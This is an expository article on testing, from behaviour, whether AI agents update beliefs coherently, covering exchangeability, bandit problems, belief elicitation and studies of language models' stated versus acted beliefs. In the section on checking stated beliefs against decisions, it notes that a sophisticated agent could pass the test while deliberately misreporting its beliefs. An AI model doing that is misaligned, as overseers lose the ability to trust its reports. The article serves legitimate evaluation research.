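# Testing from behaviour whether AI agents update their beliefs coherently

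## The question and the ideas it needs

An agent updates its beliefs coherently if a single starting opinion, revised by the rules of probability as evidence comes in, accounts for everything the agent believes later. Statisticians and economists have long used this property as a standard for rational learning. Testing for it is a practical problem with AI agents, because an outsider can usually see what such an agent does and what happens next, but cannot see its beliefs directly. In *Plans of Action*, Piermont and Teper (2016) found that, in a broad class of problems, the outsider can still test whether the agent acts on some Bayesian model, even though behaviour leaves part of the agent's beliefs undetermined.

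A program runs the front page of a news site. It shows each new visitor one of two headlines, A or B, and records whether the visitor clicks. The first three visitors see A, and only the first two click. The fourth sees B and does not click. The program then shows A to the fifth visitor. An observer who has only this log could explain the program's choices in at least three ways. The program may keep a running estimate of how often each headline draws a click, and A's estimate is now higher. It may follow a fixed rota that ignores clicks. Or it may react mainly to the latest result, in which case the same clicks in a different order could have led it to a different choice.

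The program faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options, or "arms", in which the agent sees only the outcome of the arm it took. The name comes from a gambler choosing among identical-looking slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay differently. In the basic version, each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). Slivkins contrasts seeing only the chosen arm's outcome with full feedback, as when an investor buys one stock and sees at the end of the day how every other stock moved. The news program never learns whether the fourth visitor would have clicked on A, so it sometimes has reason to try the arm it thinks is worse, to learn more about it.

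A history is the ordered list of past action-outcome pairs, here (A, click; A, click; A, no click; B, no click). A permuted history contains the same pairs in a different order.

### Bayes' rule on one arm

Philosophers use the word credence for a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept. First, credences at any one time should be probabilities: none is negative, and across all the possibilities they sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes should drop to zero, and the remaining credences should grow by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The credences before the evidence are the prior and those after it the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

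$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

For headline A alone, a click counts as a success, and p is the unknown chance of a success. An agent that begins with a uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives a posterior density proportional to p^s(1−p)^f, which is a Beta distribution with parameters s+1 and f+1. The agent's probability that the next visitor clicks is the mean of that distribution, (s+1)/(s+f+2).

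Now compare two orders of the same three outcomes. The probability of each order is the product of the agent's step-by-step predictions:

- success, success, failure: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- failure, success, success: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12

Before the third visitor, the agent's probability of a click is 3/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. But the products are equal, and both paths end at the same posterior, with a probability of 3/5 for the next click. This is because both sequences have the same probability, p²(1−p), for each value of p. Its average under the uniform prior is 1/12.

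Many simple learning rules lack this symmetry. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 1/2 and moves it halfway towards each new outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. It gives success-success-failure a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/64, and failure-success-success a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 5/8 = 5/64. Its final estimates are 7/16 and 13/16, so the order of the outcomes alone determines whether it considers a click on the headline less or more likely than not.

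### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A probability model is exchangeable if the order of observations does not affect their joint probability. The uniform-prior agent has exchangeable beliefs and the halfway agent does not. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. In symbols, for outcomes x₁, …, xₙ,

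$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\, d\pi(F)$$

Here F is a candidate law for a single outcome, and π is a probability distribution over such laws. For clicks, F is the number p. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, explains that exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes, such as clicks, amount to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. An agent with such beliefs behaves as though someone had picked a coin of unknown bias at the start and kept tossing it.

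The theorem lets an observer attribute a prior to an agent that has never declared one. If the agent's predictions are exchangeable, there is a unique prior π from which Bayes' rule would produce them, even if the agent has never represented a parameter or a prior. Piermont and Teper (2019), in *Exploration and Correlation*, count an agent with exchangeable beliefs as Bayesian because it acts as if it had a prior over the parameter behind the data and updated after each observation. Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, call the result the cornerstone of Bayesian learning theory and note that the economist David Kreps called it "the fundamental theorem of (most) statistics".

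The word "infinite" is needed. Suppose an agent is sure that an arm will succeed exactly once in two rounds, in either round with equal probability. Its beliefs are exchangeable, but no mixture of coins produces them. Any coin that can land heads once can land heads twice, and this agent gives two successes a probability of zero. Over an infinite horizon such beliefs disappear, and a success can never lower the agent's probability of another success on the same arm. (The probability of a success following a success is the average of p² divided by the average of p, which is at least the average of p.)

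Exchangeability describes the agent's information, which may look quite different from the physical process. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of drawing balls from an urn that contains white balls and balls of one other colour. The urn's composition is fixed but unknown, and the prior expresses the agent's uncertainty about it, although de Finetti's formula reads as if chance had first picked the composition from the prior. A test of exchangeability therefore tests the agent, whatever the data-generating process (the true mechanism behind the outcomes).

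A failure of exchangeability shows that an agent is incoherent only if the agent takes its environment to be stable. For a single arm, any rule that assigns a probability to the next outcome after every history defines a complete probability law over sequences, obtained by multiplying the probabilities at each step, as above. Fortini and Petrone state this as a standard result. It means that even the halfway agent is fully Bayesian under some prior over whole sequences, one in which recent outcomes are more informative than old ones. That prior would be sensible if readers' tastes drifted. Teper's *Who is a Bayesian?* shows more generally that different Bayesian models produce different patterns of behaviour, and that these differ from the patterns exchangeability produces.

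Sometimes the experimental set-up settles whether the order of the evidence carries information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a randomised drug trial in which a language model (a system trained to predict text) fills in the results of patients not yet treated. The trial's design guarantees that the order of the patients carries no information, so a model has made a mistake if its forecast depends on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first. An experimenter can make order uninformative in a bandit problem too, by keeping each arm's reward probabilities fixed and telling the agent so, although the agent may not believe it.

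Epstein and Seo object that exchangeable Bayesian beliefs require a great deal of confidence. The agent is unsure which law governs the outcomes, but it is certain that the same law governs every round, that the rounds are independent given that law, and, under well-known conditions, that enough data will reveal it. A cautious agent in a complicated environment might reasonably be less sure. The objection is strongest when the agent knows little about how the rounds are related, and much weaker when it has good reason to think they are alike.

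Checking the condition also requires more than comparing the agent's final beliefs after two orders of the same evidence. Fortini and Petrone explain that those beliefs must match, but that the agent must also have given the two orders equal probability. For example, an agent might give success a probability of 1/2 on the first trial, and on the second trial 3/4 after a success and 1/2 after a failure. After one success and one failure, in either order, it gives the next success a probability of 1/2. Its final beliefs match, but it gave success-then-failure a probability of 1/8 and failure-then-success a probability of 1/4, which no exchangeable prior allows. Accordingly, the condition that Piermont and Teper use for bandit problems, across-marginal exchangeability, compares the probabilities of whole histories.

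### Coherence, accuracy and performance

Coherence is how well an agent's beliefs fit together over time, accuracy is how close those beliefs are to the truth, and performance is how much the agent's choices earn. People easily confuse the three because a good learner tends to do well on all of them, but an agent can do well on any one without the others.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, describe a graduate student who is certain of being among the best economists in the world. The student fails the preliminary exams, applies Bayes' rule, and concludes that the professors are not clever enough to recognise this. The student is deluded but still coherent, because Bayes' rule keeps a probability of 1 at 1 whatever happens. The equivalent in a bandit problem is an agent that is certain from the start that headline A draws clicks 90% of the time and headline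 B 80%, when the true rates are 30% and 80%. The agent passes any test of coherence, even though it always shows A and so gets few clicks.

An agent can also be accurate without being coherent. If each arm's success rate is stable, an agent that estimates it from only that arm's last 100 outcomes has a standard error of at most five percentage points. But reordering the outcomes so that an old success falls within the last 100 can change the agent's estimate, which can't happen under an exchangeable prior. An agent can even perform well without being accurate or coherent. If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, an agent whose estimate for A swings between 80% and 99% with the latest outcome, while its estimate for B stays at 10%, will always choose A. No agent that doesn't know the outcomes in advance can expect to succeed more often.

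Researchers disagree about whether incoherence harms an agent. The classic argument that it does uses a Dutch Book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 and $30 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100, and so lose $5 whatever happens. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reply in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that violations of coherence are harmful in practice, or that people fail to learn to avoid the harmful ones. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, goes further and argues that, past a certain point, changes to reasoning that make judgements more accurate often make them less coherent. A Dutch Book also needs an opponent who spots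 the inconsistency and sells the tickets. A bandit problem has no such opponent, so an observer cannot infer from an agent's earnings whether it is coherent.

Researchers already measure the properties separately in language models. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and reduced the drift in the models' answer probabilities without lowering accuracy.

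### What the observer may have to work with

How much an observer can test depends heavily on the data. The possibilities below run roughly from the poorest record of choices to the richest, with stated beliefs as a separate case at the end.

- One run. The observer has a single history and the choices made along it, as in the news-site log. The permuted histories never occurred, so there is nothing to compare directly.
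- Many runs from restarts. Some histories now recur, and the observer can estimate how often the agent makes each choice after them. The supply thins out fast: with two arms and two outcomes per arm there are 4 possible pairs in each round and 1,024 histories of length five. The agent's own choices also decide which of them turn up.
- Choices after histories that the observer wrote. The observer composes a history, composes its permutation, presents each to a fresh copy of the agent and records the next choice. This reaches histories that the agent would seldom or never have produced itself.
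- A full ranking of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that names an arm for every history that might arise. Piermont and Teper assume an agent who can rank all such plans, and prove that the ranking pins down the agent's marginal beliefs, meaning its probability for each outcome of one arm, given a history. No ranking, however detailed, reveals more than these, because a plan's value never depends on outcomes of arms not taken. The data are an idealisation. Two arms with two outcomes each allow 8 distinct plans over two rounds, 128 over three and 32,768 over four.
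- Stated probabilities. The observer asks the agent for its credences, or reads them from a model's output probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) takes this route and scores models' credences for agreement with Bayes' theorem.

An agent's stated probabilities may not be the beliefs it acts on, so asking for them may not replace testing its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such mismatches are much rarer in the most capable models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes whether reported beliefs guide the agent's decisions from whether they obey the probability axioms. A mismatch could put either in doubt, and an agent could honestly report and act on beliefs that slightly violate the axioms.

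Experimenters have a much wider choice of data when testing software than when testing people. A person who has watched success, success, failure cannot then watch failure, success, success without remembering the first sequence. Showing the second order to someone else compares two people, who may have started from different priors. With a program, the experimenter can save its state, run it on one order, restore the saved state and run it on the other. For many language-model agents the history is text in the prompt, so the experimenter can write whatever history the test requires. Falck and colleagues use this to have a model continue the same observed data many times, which gives a distribution of continuations where a human forecaster would give one.

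Copying an agent makes it harder to say whose beliefs the test concerns. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the experimenters let a model reason for a while, then split it into several instances and asked each for its beliefs independently. The beliefs had shifted meaningfully during the reasoning. Two copies that receive the same history but reason differently about it may therefore disagree. An observer who compares one copy on the original history with another on the permuted history has to separate the effect of different reasoning from any effect of the order.

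## Recovering beliefs from choices

An agent's choices depend on what it believes, what it wants and how far ahead it plans. To recover its beliefs, an observer has to design the choices so that only beliefs affect what the agent picks. This is easiest in the last round of a bandit problem, when the agent has no reason to explore.

### The last round

Suppose the news program has one visitor left. It can show headline A, which earns a prize of 1 if the visitor clicks and nothing otherwise, or it can take a safe payment of s. Let μ be the program's marginal belief, here its probability of a click on A given the history so far. If the program maximises its expected prize, it shows A when μ is above s and takes the payment when μ is below s. The observer restarts the program from the same history with different values of s to find where its choice changes. If the program shows A when s is 0.55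 and takes the payment when s is 0.60, μ lies between those values. The observer can locate μ to within 1/64 in six choices by halving the interval each time.

This works only if a prize twice as large is worth twice as much to the agent. An agent that values an amount s at √s, for example, is averse to risk. With a belief of 0.6 it switches at 0.36, because √0.36 = 0.6, and an observer who ignored its risk aversion would conclude that its belief was 0.36.

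The same problem affects experiments on language models that use sums of money. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds many of its decision problems from a threshold probability p\*, offering a choice between a certain 100 and 100/p\* if some event happens. With p\* at 25%, the gamble pays 400. A model that maximises expected money takes the gamble when it thinks the event is more than 25% likely, but a model with square-root utility takes it only above 50%. Two of the paper's framings avoid money and state only how much worse one kind of error is than the other. They work if the model weighs the errors as stated.

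A better solution is to make the safe option a lottery too, with a stated chance q of winning the same prize. Write u(1) for the agent's utility from the prize and u(0) for its utility from nothing. The arm is worth μu(1) + (1−μ)u(0) and the lottery is worth qu(1) + (1−q)u(0), so the difference between them is

$$(\mu - q)\,\bigl(u(1) - u(0)\bigr)$$

As long as the agent prefers the prize to nothing, it switches exactly where q equals μ, whatever its attitude to risk.

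The lottery method still requires the agent to believe the stated chance and to treat known and unknown odds alike. Many people prefer known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, and an agent with this preference would leave the arm too early. The observer can check for it by also offering a bet that the visitor will *not* click. The switch points for the two bets should add up to 1, but an ambiguity-averse agent's will add up to less.

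An observer can also find a switch point without paying the agent anything. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent receives a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can take action a first and then bring about a given transition at most k times in n attempts, or take action b first and then bring it about more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it considers more likely. If n is 100 and the agent thinks each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, its first action switches from b to a as k rises past about 30.

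The paper proves that if an agent's failure rate on all such goals stays below a known limit, a model of its environment's transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent alone, with bounded error. This result concerns accuracy because it assumes the agent is good at reaching its goals. For an agent that may be wrong, the same switch point gives the agent's opinion, specifically the median number of successes it expects. This median can differ from the agent's mean belief when the agent is unsure of the underlying rate.

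### Why earlier rounds mislead

Now suppose the program has two visitors, one in each round. In each round it either shows A or takes the lottery with chance q, and it values both rounds equally. It starts with a uniform prior over A's click rate, so it initially believes that A has a 1/2 chance of being clicked. In the first round, it switches to the lottery at q = 5/9, which is higher than this belief.

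To see why, take a value of q between 1/3 and 2/3. If the program shows A first, it expects 1/2 from the first visitor. A click, which has probability 1/2, raises its belief to 2/3. That is above q, so it shows A again. If there is no click, its belief falls to 1/3 and it takes the lottery. Showing A first is therefore worth

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\,q = \tfrac56 + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

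If the program takes the lottery first, it learns nothing about A. It expects q from the first round, and then the better of q and 1/2 from the second. When q is at least 1/2, the total is 2q. The program is indifferent when

$$\tfrac56 + \tfrac{q}{2} = 2q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \tfrac59$$

When q is below 1/2, taking the lottery first is worth q + 1/2, which is less than 5/6 + q/2, so the program still shows A. The only switch point is 5/9. The program will give up as much as 1/18 of a prize, on average, in the first round to find out whether to show A in the second.

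The size of this distortion depends on how much the agent discounts later prizes and how many rounds remain. With two rounds, if the agent values a second-round prize at δ times a first-round one, the switch point is (3+2δ)/(6+3δ), which rises from 1/2 when δ is 0 to 5/9 when δ is 1. With three rounds and no discounting, the first-round switch point is 13/22, or about 0.59. An observer who sees a first-round switch at 5/9 therefore can't tell whether the agent believes 1/2 and plans ahead or believes 5/9 and ignores later rounds.

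The observer can get around this by testing each history of interest with only one round left. They restart the agent, supply the history, announce that one round remains, and find the switch point for each arm. This method assumes that the agent believes the announcement and that its beliefs don't depend on how many rounds are left. Multiplying the resulting beliefs along a history gives the probability that the agent assigned to that sequence of outcomes, which is required for a test of across-marginal exchangeability.

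The number of choices required grows quickly with the length of the histories. With two arms and two outcomes per arm, there are 341 histories of length four or less, so the observer needs 682 switch points. Each switch point takes six choices to find, for a total of 4,092, assuming the agent never makes a random error.

### Ranking whole plans

The last-round method assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Piermont and Teper drop this assumption in their 2016 paper and start from the agent's complete ranking of strategies, which they call plans of action. A plan may use lotteries to pick an arm, and it goes on forever, with a further plan (a continuation) after each outcome.

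They prove that if the ranking satisfies six axioms, the agent values plans as follows:

$$U_h(p) = E_p\Big[E_{\mu_{h,a}}\big[u(x) + \delta\, U_{h'}(f(x))\big]\Big]$$

Here h is the history and p the plan. The outer average is over any lottery in the plan that picks the arm a. The inner average is over the arm's outcomes x, weighted by the agent's marginal belief μ after h. Each outcome gives utility u(x) now and leads to the continuation f(x). The agent values f(x) after the longer history h′ and discounts that value by δ. Conversely, any agent that values plans in this way satisfies the axioms.

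The ranking determines every part of the formula. The discount factor and marginal beliefs are unique, and utility is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The ranking does not, in general, determine beliefs about several arms together.

An observer could use the formula to find each part in turn, starting with plans whose odds are all known. The observer sets the utility of the prize at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. If neither option includes any other prize, an agent with discount factor δ is indifferent between a certain prize next round and a chance δ of the prize now, so the observer can find δ by varying the chance until the agent is indifferent. The utility of any other prize can be found in the same way, from the agent's choices between lotteries with known odds.

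To recover the agent's belief about arm A, the observer compares two plans that both begin by pulling A. Under the first plan, a success brings the prize in the next round and a failure brings nothing. Under the second, the next round is a lottery with chance q of the prize, regardless of A's outcome. The agent's expected gain from A in the first round is the same in both plans, so it cancels out. Seeing A's outcome can't help the agent either, because it makes no later choices that depend on what it has learned. The agent is therefore indifferent when q equals the probability it assigns to A succeeding. This comparison removes the 5/9 distortion without making the first round the last one.

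Five of the axioms are close relatives of standard ones:

- After every history, the ranking obeys the usual axioms of expected utility.
- The agent expects every arm to produce some outcome.
- Its ranking of plans with known odds does not change with the history.
- In those plans, the value of today's prize does not depend on what comes tomorrow.
- Once the arm is fixed, the agent doesn't care whether a lottery over continuations is resolved before or after the arm's outcome.

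The sixth axiom, proportionality, is new. An outcome in a bandit problem matters to the agent because it gives an immediate prize and determines which branch of the plan comes next. An observer could therefore infer the agent's belief about A either from its bets on the branches or from the value it puts on A's immediate prize. Proportionality requires these two inferred beliefs to agree. Suppose an agent bets on A's outcomes exactly as it would bet on a lottery with a known 60% chance of success. If A and the lottery offer the same prize and lead to the same continuations with known odds, the agent must be indifferent between them. An agent that bets on A as if its chance were 60%, but values its immediate prize as if the chance were 80%, breaks the axiom because no single belief about A explains both kinds of choice.

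Satisfying the six axioms does not make an agent coherent. Piermont and Teper note that the axioms put no restriction on how beliefs change from one history to the next, so even the halfway agent can satisfy all six. The theorem lets the observer recover a complete set of marginal beliefs, but the observer must test separately whether they fit a single exchangeable prior.

No one could collect the full ranking, because it covers infinitely many plans with arbitrary lotteries inserted at any point. Even with the full ranking, an observer could not infer beliefs after histories that the agent considers impossible, since the agent would not care what a plan prescribed there. An experimenter can present such histories to a program directly, so most practical tests will probably resemble the last-round method. The theorem gives a reason to think that the marginal beliefs these tests measure are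 well defined.

### Different beliefs, same choices

Real experiments usually offer far fewer choices, often with only one set of payoffs, so very different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, examine this problem in a simple task. Two bingo cages, A and B, hold known and different mixtures of balls. A random device with known odds selects one cage. The subject sees some balls drawn from it, with replacement, and then says which cage was selected. Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior, and the best strategy is to name the more probable cage.

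If subjects make no random errors, a continuous range of non-Bayesian posteriors leads to this same best strategy. For example, suppose two-thirds of the balls in cage A and one-third of those in cage B are red, the cages are equally likely, and the subject sees two red balls and one blue. The correct probability of A is 2/3, but a subject who thinks it is 55% or 90% also names A, so the observer learns only whether the subject puts the probability above or below 50%.

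Random errors make beliefs even harder to recover from choices. In a common model of noisy choice, the logit model, the probability of naming A depends on the difference in expected payoff divided by the amount of noise. If a subject's beliefs are always 60% as far from 1/2 as a Bayesian's, and its choices have 60% as much noise, the two name A equally often in every case. For instance, after two red balls and one blue, the Bayesian's belief is 2/3 and the other subject's is 0.6. With noise levels of 0.3 and 0.18 respectively, both name A about 75% of the time. Consistent with this, Mu and colleagues find that noisy Bayesians are hard to tell from non-Bayesians.

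Changing the payoffs can distinguish a noiseless Bayesian who gives A a probability of 2/3 from a subject who gives it 90%. If a correct answer of B pays three times as much as a correct answer of A, naming A is worthwhile only when its probability is above 3/4, so the Bayesian names B while the other subject still names A. Mu and colleagues show in a later version of their paper that biased beliefs can be optimal for one payoff function, but only Bayesian beliefs, acted on without noise, are optimal for all of them. Varying the lottery's chance q in the last-round method has the same effect, because each value of q tests the belief against a different threshold.

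Their data come from four earlier experiments with people. In two of these, 257 students in California and 79 in Wisconsin chose a cage. In the other two, 22 students in Virginia and 24 people online stated the probability of cage A under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which elicits the switch point directly. After the subject states a probability, a random device draws a number. If the number is higher than the stated probability, the subject plays a lottery whose chance of winning is that number. Otherwise, the subject wins if the cage was A, so stating one's true belief gives the best chance of winning.

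Mu and colleagues gave the same tasks to three generations of ChatGPT. They measured efficiency, meaning a subject's expected payoff as a share of what an ideal Bayesian would earn. To separate beliefs from noise, they also fitted a statistical model that assumes a particular mathematical form for each.

| Subjects | Efficiency | What the study found about their beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Only about half fit the description of a noisy Bayesian |
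| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 75% | Ignored the prior odds of the cages |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 93% | Generally used Bayes' rule but made algebraic mistakes |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | Used Bayes' rule with far fewer mistakes |

In a limited trial, the later model o1 reached an efficiency close to 100%. These models are all now old, so the trend matters more than the individual scores. People came close to the maximum although many had biased beliefs. The diagnoses of the ChatGPT models rest partly on their written reasoning, which may not fully describe how they reached their answers.

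The cage task also tests something narrower than coherence, because the experimenter supplies the prior and the composition of the cages, so only one posterior is correct. A subject who distrusted the random device and updated perfectly from a different prior would be coherent but would count as biased.

### Asking the agent instead

Instead of arranging thousands of choices, an observer could infer beliefs from the experiments an agent proposes, or ask the agent what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gives a way to check the agent's answers against its decisions without assuming a particular utility function. The method tests whether the stated probabilities could be the true beliefs of some approximately rational agent that makes the observed choices. Such an agent may choose with some randomness, but its utility depends only on its action and the true state.

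Two conditions must hold. The first is conditional independence, which means that once the stated belief is known, the agent's action should carry no further information about the truth. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 18 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 12 have it. The stated probability is right on average, but the disease rate is 45% among the patients it diagnosed and 20% among the rest. The model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. A model with inaccurate beliefs can still pass if it acts on the beliefs it reports.

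The other condition, monotonicity, is that as the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the disease is present. With only two actions, this means the model diagnoses the disease more often. With a third action, such as deferring the decision, the test is whether the three actions can be assigned relative values so that the average value of the chosen action rises with the stated probability. If no such values exist, the stated beliefs can't be guiding the choices in the required way.

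Both conditions hold if and only if some approximately rational agent with exactly those beliefs would produce the same data. Meeting them does not prove that the model holds the beliefs, and according to the paper, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting.

The experiments used four diagnostic tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, and children brought in with fever or with crying. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the fever and crying cases came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 cases and ran them five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

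Conditional independence failed for all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated belief alone, and then from the belief and action together. The table gives the average reduction in squared prediction error from adding the action. This reduction would be zero if the stated belief contained all the relevant information.

| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
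|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Monotonicity held up better. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear increase, six were consistent with a flat or weakly increasing relationship, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated the condition.

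Conditional independence can fail even when a model is not hiding its beliefs. If a model acts on a stable belief but reports it with random error, its action will carry information that the report lacks. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reduces this error by asking for each probability five times and averaging the answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats both reported probabilities and decisions as noisy signs of one underlying belief.

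That study was in effect a switch-point experiment that allowed for noise. It gave each model 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and stated a probability threshold, how much worse one error was than the other, or betting odds. The researchers chose the numbers so that these three versions should lead to the same decision. For example, a 33% threshold is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet at 2:1.

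For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted answers to prompts the researchers had held back, explaining roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. These models' stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief. Weaker models were less predictable, and their answers to different versions of a decision sometimes seemed to reflect the same belief on different numerical scales. A switch point measured with betting odds might then differ from one measured with penalties for errors, even if the belief had not changed.

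*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* also tested whether the models' stated beliefs were consistent with each other. It asked for a patient's probability of disease, first without some detail and then for each value the detail might take. Suppose a model thinks a patient of unknown age is equally likely to be under or over 60, and gives a 10% chance of disease if the patient is under 60 and 40% if over. Its probability when the age is unknown should be the average of the two, 25%. The language models' answers typically departed from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true frequencies, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

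## The symmetry test for an agent that sees one outcome at a time

From an agent's switch points, an observer can infer one number for each arm after each history, the agent's marginal belief. De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply directly to these numbers because its condition concerns whole observations. In a bandit problem, a whole observation is what every arm would have produced in one period. For the news program, that is whether a visitor would have clicked on A and whether the same visitor would have clicked on B. The program shows each visitor only one headline, so an observer cannot infer from its choices how likely it thinks a visitor is to click on both.

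Piermont and Teper (2019) avoid this problem with a condition on the marginal beliefs alone. The condition holds exactly when some exchangeable model of all the arms together could have produced those beliefs.

### From marginal beliefs to the probability of a history

Write μ with subscripts h and a for the agent's belief about arm a after history h. Multiplying these beliefs along a history gives the probability of the whole history:

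$$P(a_1,x_1;\ldots;a_n,x_n)=\mu_{\varnothing,a_1}(x_1)\cdot\mu_{(a_1,x_1),a_2}(x_2)\cdots\mu_{(a_1,x_1;\ldots;a_{n-1},x_{n-1}),a_n}(x_n)$$

For example, suppose the news program treats both headlines as having the same unknown click rate, with a uniform prior over that rate. It assigns probability 1/2 to a click on A. After that click, it assigns probability 2/3 to a click on B, and so 1/3 to no click on B. The history (A, click; B, no click) therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

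This number is the probability of the outcomes if someone pulls the arms in that order. It leaves out how likely the agent is to choose those arms. A program that always shows A first will never produce a history that begins with B, but it still has a belief about B before the first visitor arrives, so such a history has a probability. An observer can't estimate these probabilities by counting how often each history appears in a log, because those frequencies depend on the true click rates and the program's choices.

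The formula also assumes that the agent's belief about today's outcome does not depend on which arms it will pull later. The theory does not cover an agent that thinks A is more likely to succeed today because it plans to try B tomorrow.

### The condition and the theorem

Marginal beliefs satisfy across-marginal exchangeability if every history has the same probability as each of its permuted histories. For any reordering π of the rounds,

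$$P(h)=P(\pi h)$$

When a history is permuted, each outcome moves with its action. In the example, the permuted history is (B, no click; A, click), and the program also gives it a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. With two arms and two outcomes per arm, there are 256 histories of length four. They fall into 35 groups, and the histories within a group contain the same four action-outcome pairs in different orders. A coherent agent must give every history in a group the same probability.

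For problems with no last round, Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper states that an agent's marginal beliefs fit some exchangeable model of all the arms if and only if they satisfy across-marginal exchangeability.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose the agent has an exchangeable model of all the arms. In this model, the history (A, click; B, no click) is the event that visitor 1 would click on A and visitor 2 would not click on B. The permuted history is the event that visitor 1 would not click on B and visitor 2 would click on A. These events differ only in which visitor comes first, so they have the same probability under an exchangeable model. The agent's marginal beliefs are the model's conditional probabilities, so multiplying them along a history gives the model's probability of the whole event. The two products are therefore equal, and the same argument works for histories of any length.

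The other direction is harder because the observer has to build a joint model out of beliefs about single arms. Some events involve several arms in the same period, such as visitor 1 being willing to click on both headlines, and no history corresponds to them. Piermont and Teper solve this by moving parts of the event to other periods until it restricts at most one arm in each. Here the observer leaves the click on A with visitor 1 and moves the click on B to visitor 2. The result is an ordinary history, (A, click; B, click), with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The joint model gives the original event the same probability.

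Larger events need longer histories. To find the probability that two successive visitors would each click on both headlines, the observer needs four rounds, two with A and two with B. The program gives four clicks in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5, so this is also the model's probability for the event.

Across-marginal exchangeability keeps the model from being ambiguous. The observer could have put the four clicks in the order A, A, B, B or the order B, A, B, A, and the condition ensures that both give the same answer. It also makes the model exchangeable, since reordering the periods of an event only permutes the same history.

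The probabilities must also add up. The model assigns probability 1/3 to a visitor who would click on both headlines and 1/6 to one who would click on A but not B. These sum to 1/2, the program's probability for a click on A. Piermont and Teper prove that the probabilities always add up in this way and that the model extends to events involving infinitely many periods. Their model is strongly exchangeable, meaning that its probabilities stay the same when each arm's outcomes are reordered separately. It is the only strongly exchangeable model that fits the beliefs.

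An agent can pass the test even if its own joint model is not exchangeable, because the test checks whether any exchangeable model could account for the agent's behaviour. Piermont and Teper imagine someone who believes that two fair coins always match in odd periods and are independent in even ones. This belief violates exchangeability because it treats periods differently. But the person gives each coin a 1/2 probability of heads whatever has happened before, and these marginal beliefs also fit an exchangeable model in which the coins are always independent, so the person passes.

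### When the rounds run out

The construction relies on spare periods, and a problem with a fixed number of rounds may not have enough of them. Piermont and Teper give a different argument for this case. Suppose there are n rounds and that some joint model η, exchangeable or not, fits the agent's marginal beliefs. Define a new model by averaging η over all n! orders of the rounds:

$$\zeta(E)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\eta(\pi E)$$

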